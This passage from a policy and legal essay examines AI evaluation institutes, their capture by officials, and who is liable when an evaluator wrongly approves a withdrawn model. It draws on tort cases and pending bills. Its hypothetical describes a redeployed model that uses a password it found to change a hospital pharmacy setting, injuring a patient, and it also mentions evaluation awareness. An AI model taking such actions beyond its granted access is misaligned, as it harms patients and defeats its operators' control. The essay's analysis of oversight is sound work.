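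Events in 2026 support both arguments. CAISI had no veto, and the White House still replaced its director and stopped its reports, so a lack of power does little to prevent interference. But officials fought harder over testing once the executive order had made it more important. A veto would probably make CAISI harder to ignore, but it would also give others more reason to try to control it.

The harm from capture also depends on whether it leads the institute to approve or refuse models. If a captured institute approves everything, developers release the same models as they would under advisory testing, but the public may wrongly trust the approval. If it refuses models from companies the president dislikes, some safe and useful models stay off the market. A veto would give officials firmer legal grounds for blocking those companies' models than the June export controls did, so the law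 needs to make the institute hard to capture.

### Protecting the director and the budget

A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct or neglect, would have made it unlawful to replace a CAISI director because of a previous employer. Senate confirmation alone protects a director much less. In August 2025, Trump fired Susan Monarez, the Senate-confirmed head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, less than a month after she took office, following a clash over vaccine policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump CDC director ousted less than a month after taking office*. The White House said she wasn't aligned with the president's goals, and her lawyers said she was targeted for standing up for science, as Kapoor (2025) reports in *CDC head fired after 4 weeks leading US public health agency*.

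Legislators shouldn't rely on fixed terms alone, because presidents may contest them. *Actions Taken by U.S. Representative Ed Case in Opposition to Trump Administration* (2026), from Case's office, lists lawsuits over the firing of Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission and the National Labor Relations Board. Fixed terms also don't help while a post is vacant, so the law should name a career official to take over automatically.

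The institute's funding needs protection too. The Pentagon has an independent office that tests new weapons, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that cuts ordered by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. A multi-year appropriation that a department head couldn't redirect would make it harder to impose similar cuts on an AI institute. Compulsory fees from developers could also work, as long as no developer could reduce its fee by complaining about a result.

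Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, to the Energy, State or War Department. This would reduce the conflict between testing AI models and promoting growth, but CAISI would still be under political control. The Energy Department also has its own ties to AI companies through a supercomputing agreement.

### Recusal, cooling-off and published reasons

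Recusal rules would let an institute hire people from industry while keeping them out of decisions about their former employers. But Burns would have had to stay out of decisions about two of the most important developers, and a director with that restriction is of limited use. Recusal works better for testers, because a colleague can replace them. It should also cover political officials with financial ties to a developer or its rivals, since they had more influence than CAISI in June.

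Cooling-off rules restrict the jobs that institute staff can take after they leave. A one-year wait before joining a developer would span several model releases and make a favourable report less useful for getting a job there. A much longer wait would discourage recruits who already expect to earn less in government.

A duty to publish reasons would make improper orders more visible, but the institute might not comply. The Pentagon's test office must by law post its annual reports online, yet it now restricts them to people with a Defense Department access card. A defence official said adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of military weaknesses from the reports. An AI institute could make a similar argument about its cyber findings, and would sometimes be right. The law could let the institute withhold attack details but require it to publish its conclusion, the access it had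 and the tests it couldn't run. Someone outside the executive branch would also need the right to sue if publication stopped.

### Courts, scientists and the final decision

Judicial review is better at correcting decisions that punish a developer than decisions that favour one. A developer whose model the institute refuses has a strong reason to sue, and a judge can examine the institute's published reasons. If the institute wrongly approves a favoured company's model, the people at risk may never find out, and may have no right to sue if they do. Publishing how long each review took and what the institute required would make unequal treatment easier to spot, though with only five developers there would be few comparisons to make.

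Separating the technical finding from the final decision would help with both problems. For a withdrawn model, the institute's scientists would report whether they could still reproduce the fault, how often it occurred and how confident they were. A named official would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable and explain any departure from the scientists' advice. The scientists should send their report to Congress and the official at the same time, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it.

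An elected government may legitimately accept a risk that its scientists would not, but it should have to do so openly, without changing their estimate. Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it aren't entirely separate, because scoring choices affect the estimate, so the scientists should make those choices without direction from the official who will decide. That would be difficult under the reported plan for CAISI, in which its leaders would answer to White House officials who also help decide what happens to the models.

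## Who answers for a wrong approval

Honest scientists and an official who decides in the open will still sometimes approve a dangerous model. In the earlier example, a model was withdrawn for using an administrator's password it found while repairing a customer's software. Suppose the developer retrains it, an outside evaluator approves the retrained model, and it goes back on sale. Three months later, a software company uses it on a hospital's billing system. The model finds a password to the hospital's pharmacy system, logs in and changes a setting, which switches off drug allergy warnings. One patient has a severe reaction. The hospital cancels operations while it restores the system, and loses $3 million.

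The evaluator, the government and the developer all play a part in a wrong approval. A court might order one of them to pay damages. The evaluator could lose its licence, and the developer could lose permission to sell the model. Officials may have to answer to Congress and to voters even if nobody broke the law.

An approval can be wrong even when nobody was at fault, as in the earlier calculation, where 2.6% of the repaired models that passed a fairly good test were still dangerous.

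### The evaluator's duty of care

To win a negligence claim against the evaluator, the patient or the hospital would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable evaluator would have, and that this caused the harm. Proving the duty is the first obstacle, because the evaluator's contract is with the developer.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet that made an insolvent rubber importer look healthy. They supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. Ultramares lent the importer money, relying on the certificate, and lost it. New York's highest court held that the accountants weren't liable to Ultramares for negligence, because one careless mistake could then expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate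 amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." But it let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, which could cover accountants who certified figures without genuinely believing them.

This reasoning would probably defeat the hospital's claim for lost income. Many states have since relaxed the rule for a limited group of people who the auditor knows will rely on its work. But the hospital was one of millions of organisations the model might have affected, and it never saw the evaluator's report.

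*Ultramares* is a weaker obstacle for the patient, who was physically injured. Many American courts apply a separate principle to physical harm, under which someone who takes on work that protects other people can be liable to them for doing it carelessly. The injured person must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over someone else's duty to them, or that someone relied on the work.

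Two English decisions make a similar distinction. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), a cargo ship's hull cracked. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, first called for permanent repairs but then let the ship sail with temporary ones. It sank about a week later with cargo worth roughly $6 million. The cargo owners recovered about $500,000 from the shipowner and sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords held by four to one that the society owed them no duty of care, even if its surveyor had been careless.

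The facts closely resemble redeployment, since an inspector approved a repair and the repair failed. But the decision depended heavily on shipping law. International rules already divided losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who had insured themselves on that basis, and a claim against the society would have upset that division. The Lords added that classification societies worked for the safety of everyone at sea and might become more defensive if cargo owners could sue them. Both of those points could help a nonprofit such as METR, but no international agreement divides losses between AI developers and hospitals.

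In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for a passenger injured when a home-built light aircraft crashed. An inspector had certified the aircraft as fit to fly, allegedly without noticing that its gearbox didn't suit its propeller. The court held that the inspector and the flying association he worked for owed the passenger a duty of care. The aircraft couldn't lawfully fly without the certificate, and the harm was a personal injury.

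Both courts decided only whether a duty existed, so neither decision shows how careful an inspector has to be. Together they suggest an English court would be much more receptive to the patient's claim than to the hospital's. *Perrett* is also closer to binding sign-off than to advisory testing, because the aircraft needed the inspector's approval.

### The breast implant litigation

The lawsuits over PIP breast implants show how long such questions can take to settle. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system under European medical device law. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, and many of the affected women sued TÜV Rheinland.

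Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV would have discovered the switch if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records, but that it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that certifiers' work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a patient could claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

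Other claimants did better. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a certifier could be liable to patients under laws that protect them, and sent a health insurer's claim back to a lower court. France's highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

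These rulings concern a particular European system, in which TÜV mainly certified PIP's procedures rather than individual implants. But the duty to investigate evidence of a problem would demand a lot of an evaluator when a developer wants to redeploy a withdrawn model. TÜV could argue that it had seen nothing suspicious for years, whereas this evaluator would already have proof that the model had misbehaved. It would struggle to defend accepting the developer's description of the repair without checking it.

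### Reliance and causation

In a claim over a careless statement, the claimant normally has to show that somebody relied on it. Ultramares could show this, but the hospital didn't know the evaluator's report existed. The patient's best argument is that the legal requirement for approval should count as reliance on everyone's behalf, because it kept the model off the market until the evaluator approved it.

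Giving an evaluator a veto increases its legal exposure. Under advisory testing, the evaluator can argue that the developer would have released the model whatever the report concluded. It can't easily argue that under binding sign-off, because a refusal would have blocked the release.

The patient must also show that the evaluator was careless and that careful testing would probably have found the fault. Some carelessness would be easy to show. If the unrepaired model overstepped in 6% of runs and the evaluator approved the repair after 20 replays without a failure, an expert witness could testify that even the unrepaired model would pass that test 29% of the time. An evaluator that ran thousands of varied tests and missed a rare failure would have a good defence.

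Whether an injured person can prove that a careless approval caused an accident depends on how good the best tests are. Suppose a careless evaluator passes 50 of every 100 dangerous models, and a careful one would pass only 10 of those 50. Careful testing would have caught the other 40, so the chance that it would have prevented the accident is 80%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. If even a careful evaluator would pass 30 of the 50, the chance falls to 40% and the injured person loses, although the evaluator was just as careless. Negligence law therefore gives evaluators the weakest reason to take care when the available tests are poor, as tests for deception still are.

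### Contracts and insurance

An evaluator can use its contract with the developer to limit how much the developer may claim from it, for instance to the amount of its fee. That limit doesn't bind a patient harmed by the model, who never signed the contract. A notice that the report is only for the developer's use can weaken a claim based on reliance on the report, but English law doesn't let a business use a notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or personal injury.

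The evaluator could also ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover any damages the evaluator has to pay. This would protect a small evaluator without reducing the patient's compensation. But the evaluator would then rely on the developer to avoid bankruptcy and would have less reason to be careful.

Professional liability insurance avoids the dependence on the developer. Insurers would also have a reason to examine evaluators' methods and charge careless evaluators more. But insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI approvals. These policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a small evaluator closes, a patient injured two years later may have no insurer to pay them unless the evaluator bought extended cover.

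### Enough liability to encourage care

A hypothetical evaluator charges $400,000 per approval and has $2 million in assets. One in 1,000 of its approvals in ordinary cases, and one in 100 in hard cases, leads to a successful $100 million claim. The table shows its expected cost per approval if it buys full insurance at cost.

| Limit on liability | Ordinary case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $1 million |
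| $4 million | $4,000 | $40,000 |

Without a limit on its liability, the evaluator loses money on every hard case it approves, so it will refuse them all, even those where the model would do far more good than harm. A wrong refusal costs it nothing unless the developer can sue. Liability therefore gives a private evaluator the same bias towards refusal as an agency that fears blame for accidents.

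A large company such as Accenture could absorb the occasional loss, but a small nonprofit might leave the field, which would be a serious problem when qualified evaluators are already so scarce. Going without insurance wouldn't make the small evaluator careful enough. If it has $2 million and faces a $100 million claim, it can lose only the $2 million. The other $98 million gives it no further reason to take care, and the victims don't get that money.

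A $4 million limit with compulsory insurance looks more sensible. At ten times the fee, it still makes carelessness expensive, but the evaluator can afford to approve a hard case when the evidence supports it. The limit shouldn't apply to an evaluator that lies about its tests. Rewarding accuracy can also encourage care. In the Gujarat experiment, it seems to have improved auditors' reports without any lawsuits.

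### Protecting researchers without excusing careless approvals

Evaluators sometimes ask for a legal "safe harbor", a term that can refer to two very different protections.

At a 2024 workshop, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the evaluation group Humane Intelligence met developers and officials to discuss outside testing. Many speakers wanted more legal and technical protection for evaluators, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software security has rules about whom to tell when a tester finds a flaw, but that he had to improvise with AI. A researcher who attacks a chatbot to find its weaknesses may break the developer's terms of use and may fear a lawsuit or a closed account. A safe harbor for good-faith research protects that researcher from the company under test and lets more people look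 for faults, with very little loss to the public.

If evaluators have immunity for negligent approval, the people they were supposed to keep safe cannot hold them liable. A law can shield researchers and still hold evaluators responsible for careless work. Researchers only publish information, while an evaluator's approval lets a model back onto the market, and the evaluator is usually paid for it.

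The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would give licensed verifiers the broader kind of immunity. If a verifier held a licence when it assessed a model, nobody could sue it for losses from a catastrophic risk that came about in that model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, so even gross carelessness wouldn't meet it. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidelines could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

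The immunity also covers only catastrophic risks, which oddly means it protects the verifier only when the harm is very large. The hospital accident falls far below the bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the patient could still try an ordinary negligence claim. If the same mistake seriously injured 60 patients, the verifier would probably be immune.

There is a reasonable case for some protection, because no insurer could cover a true catastrophe and an evaluator facing ruin might refuse to approve any powerful model. A cap on damages would address that concern while keeping some liability for carelessness. Under the bill, a verifier could still lose its licence, but that compensates nobody and would do little to deter a verifier that is about to close. The immunity covers only licensed verifiers, not the annual compliance auditors that the bill requires for large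 developers.

### When the US government has to pay

If a government agency approved the model, the patient would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The law lets people claim damages when a federal employee's negligence harms them, if a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. Its most important exception here is the discretionary-function exception, which protects officials' policy judgements, even bad ones.

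*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire that started in a lavatory waste bin, filled a Boeing 707 with smoke and killed most of the people on board. Federal officials had certified the aircraft design years earlier, although the bin allegedly failed to meet fire safety rules. They relied mainly on the manufacturer to comply and checked only some of its work. The Supreme Court held that the government couldn't be sued over the decision to use spot checks or over how officials carried them out, because both involved choices about how to use limited staff to make flying safer.

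*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited this protection. A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving the test data that regulations required, and had released a batch that failed the safety standards. The Supreme Court held that the protection doesn't apply when a law or regulation specifies exactly what officials must do, because they have no choice to make. The family could therefore pursue the claim about the missing data. The claim about the batch could proceed if, as the family alleged, official policy forbade the release of any batch that failed.

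Suppose a law required CAISI to obtain the developer's test records and reproduce the original fault before it approved a withdrawn model. If CAISI approved the model without the records, the patient could rely on *Berkovitz*. If CAISI did everything the law required and judged that one failure in 1,000 tasks was acceptable, the patient's claim would probably fail. If the law instead let CAISI decide what to check, and it chose not to test the model on hospital software, CAISI would probably be protected under *Varig*.

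This gives legislators a reason to require an agency to obtain the records, reproduce the fault and publish its reasons. Those duties would stay useful much longer than a particular test or pass mark. The agency may prefer vague duties because they are easier to fulfil and harder to sue over.

The FRONTIER Act includes both mandatory and discretionary duties. The Under Secretary "shall review" each incident report from a developer but "may" order a new assessment after an incident. The Under Secretary would breach a duty by leaving a report unread, but deciding not to order an assessment after reading it would almost certainly be a protected choice. Even if the report went unread, the patient would have to prove that reading it would have prevented the accident.

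The 1946 Act also excludes claims that arise from a misrepresentation, and the government might invoke that exclusion if the approval was simply a wrong statement about the model. The Act doesn't cover injuries suffered abroad, so a patient in a Canadian hospital would have no claim under it. It also generally excludes the negligence of independent contractors, so if the government hired a private evaluator, a patient usually couldn't make the government pay for the evaluator's carelessness. If the law also granted immunity like the FRONTIER Act's, the victims of a catastrophe might have nobody to sue except the developer and its customers.

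Federal employees who act within their jobs are also personally immune from ordinary negligence claims. The official who approved the model might have to resign or explain the decision to Congress, but wouldn't pay the patient. Political responsibility is therefore more realistic for most government approvals. It works only if people can find out who decided and what that person knew. If the official and the evaluator can blame each other, the official may avoid responsibility altogether.

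### Whether approval protects the developer

The developer trained the model, chose to sell it again, earned most of the money and has the most to pay damages with. Its best defence might be that an outside body had approved the model, a defence that American law on medical products treats in two different ways.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during an operation on Charles Riegel. The FDA had approved the device before it went on sale. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on such devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that this ruled out Riegel's state-law claims about the safety of the approved design. Patients could still sue a manufacturer that had broken the federal requirements.

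The case for this rule is that a jury sees only the injured patient, while an agency also has to consider the people the product helped. The court also noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on the average review of this kind. In an earlier case, the court had refused to give the same protection to devices that went through a much quicker review.

Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. She won damages from the manufacturer because the drug's label lacked a stronger warning, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let her keep them even though the FDA had approved the label. Congress had not barred state claims about prescription drugs the way it had for medical devices. The manufacturer could also have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and it hadn't shown clear evidence that the FDA would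 have rejected the change.

The two cases show that much depends on what Congress writes, not that courts trust the FDA more on devices than on drugs. An AI law that required approval but didn't mention state claims would resemble the law in *Wyeth*. A developer would have a stronger defence if the law also forbade it to change an approved model without permission. A sensible statute would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and tell the regulator afterwards.

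*Wyeth* is the better model for redeployment. The court observed that drug companies have better access to information about their products than the FDA does, especially after they go on sale. Likewise, an AI developer can see records of the model's work that the evaluator may never have had. If approval ended the developer's liability, the developer would have less reason to look for signs that the old behaviour was returning. *Riegel*'s approach is more reasonable when the review is more thorough, but a few weeks of testing that can't rule out evaluation awareness isn't thorough enough to justify it.

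A developer might also obtain approval by hiding a failed test. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients couldn't bring state claims based on a company's alleged fraud against the FDA, because punishing such fraud was the agency's job. If Congress wants approval to protect AI developers, it should say expressly that a developer loses this protection by withholding relevant evidence.

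### The European rule from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness.

If the accident happened in Europe, the patient would have a fairly strong claim. A court deciding whether the model was defective has to consider any earlier recall or other safety intervention by an authority or the manufacturer, so the original withdrawal would be part of the evidence. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the model was defective if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the patient shows that a defect is likely.

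Outside approval doesn't by itself protect a developer from liability. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but permission to sell a model doesn't require the developer to make it overstep. The manufacturer may also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though some countries can restrict this defence. A developer that had already withdrawn the model for the same behaviour would struggle to use it.

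The hospital couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for professional purposes, and loss of data that they don't use professionally at all. The directive also doesn't make evaluators liable, so a claim against one would depend on national law, as in the PIP cases.

### Liability clauses in the American laws and proposals

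California started with strong legal protection for developers and ended with almost none. SB 813 originally gave a developer an affirmative defence if an approved private body had certified its model at the time of the injury, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". Under that version, the hospital patient would have lost the case against the developer even if the certifier had been careless. A later draft replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The patient could have overturned that presumption with evidence such as a concealed test failure.

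The legislature dropped both. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final text makes an audit that follows the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The developer can show the audit to the jury, and the patient can argue that it proves very little. The patient would often have a point, because these audits examine internal controls and don't establish that a particular model is safe. The law also doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for choosing verifiers.

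| Law or proposal | Evaluator's liability | Effect of approval or compliance on claims against the developer | Signatures and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No special protection | Evidence, but not conclusive | Verifiers report yearly on their methods and funding |
| AB 1405 (California) | No special protection | Not addressed | The auditor signs the report and keeps records for 10 years |
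| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Immunity for catastrophic losses, with a narrow exception | Not addressed, and general state laws survive | The lead assessor signs, and both sides keep records for 5 years |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Not addressed | No "blanket safe harbors" | The developer publishes findings and its response |
| Anthropic's framework | Not addressed | No immunity, safe harbor or presumption | The developer names an accountable officer |

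AB 1405 helps an injured patient mainly by preserving evidence. From 2029, auditors in California must register. Their reports must describe what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General, after a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

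The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers much more than developers. It wouldn't make a verifier's favourable report a defence for the developer, and it would preserve generally applicable state laws, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims should survive. A developer might still argue that some of these claims conflict with the bill's ban on new state requirements for AI disclosure and audits. The sponsors are already revising the bill, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by expressly preserving claims for injury and property damage.

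Anthropic's proposal is the clearest of those in the table. Under it, following federal rules would not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law, and federal law wouldn't displace state common-law claims. OpenAI wants the law to preserve accountability for severe harms without "blanket safe harbors". That leaves room for narrower safe harbors, and one patient's injury might not count as a severe harm. Khan notes in her commentary on the blueprint that it doesn't specify the standard of care, who could sue, or whether compliance would protect the developer or only be evidence of care. Neither company explains what an evaluator should pay for a negligent approval.

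### Ways to divide responsibility

The simplest arrangement is to make the developer pay for all the damage. International treaties on nuclear accidents work roughly this way, making the plant's operator liable instead of its suppliers. Anyone harmed would know whom to sue, and evaluators could write candid reports without fear of ruinous lawsuits. But an evaluator that can't be sued needs some other reason to be careful, such as the risk of losing its licence. A developer could also go bankrupt after a catastrophe, so a law could require developers to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund for losses that exceed it.

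The developer could instead remain responsible for the full loss and recover a limited share from a careless evaluator. In the hospital case, the developer would compensate the patient and then claim up to $4 million from the evaluator's insurer if the evaluator had skipped an obvious test. The developer would lose that right if it had withheld evidence. This arrangement seems better than either full liability or immunity for evaluators. But a developer could threaten a claim to punish an evaluator it disliked, so a court or an independent panel should decide whether the claim can proceed.

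The software company that used the model should carry some responsibility too, particularly if it ignored a condition of the approval. If the evaluator had approved the model only for work under human supervision and the company let it run unsupervised overnight, most of the fault might be the company's. But if the developer had advertised the model for unsupervised work, much of that fault would be the developer's instead.

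The government's share of liability could be narrow but enforceable. Congress could waive immunity when an agency skips a mandatory step, but keep it for honest judgements about how much risk to accept. Allowing lawsuits over every disputed judgement would probably make officials refuse more models.

Naming the decision-maker would help under any of these arrangements. Anthropic's proposal would identify the officer accountable for a developer's safety framework, but not the person who decided to return a particular model to service. A redeployment law could require signatures from the executive who requests the return, the lead evaluator, and the official who approves it. The official still wouldn't be personally liable for an honest mistake, but couldn't claim that a committee made the decision. Organisations may give the task to someone junior who can take the blame, so the law should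 require a person with real authority to stop the release.

Each signature should have a written record, completed before the model returns. It should identify the exact version, the tests and their results, any evidence the developer refused to provide, any disagreement among the evaluators, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The FRONTIER Act would require part of this. A verifier's lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing important, and the verifier would have seven days to file a correction after deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Commerce Secretary would have to publish the reasons for lifting an emergency order, with redactions, but would only have to notify Congress if the order expired. A model that the developer had withdrawn voluntarily could return without a government decision.

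A written record would make the hospital case much easier to resolve, even though cautious people may fill it with warnings and the government could use it to show that a mistake was a protected judgement. If the record showed that the evaluator had run only 20 replays, the evaluator would have to explain why. If it showed that the evaluator had warned about unsupervised work and the official had approved it anyway, Congress would know which official to question. And if the developer had left a failed test out of the file, the patient's lawyers could compare the file with the developer's own records.
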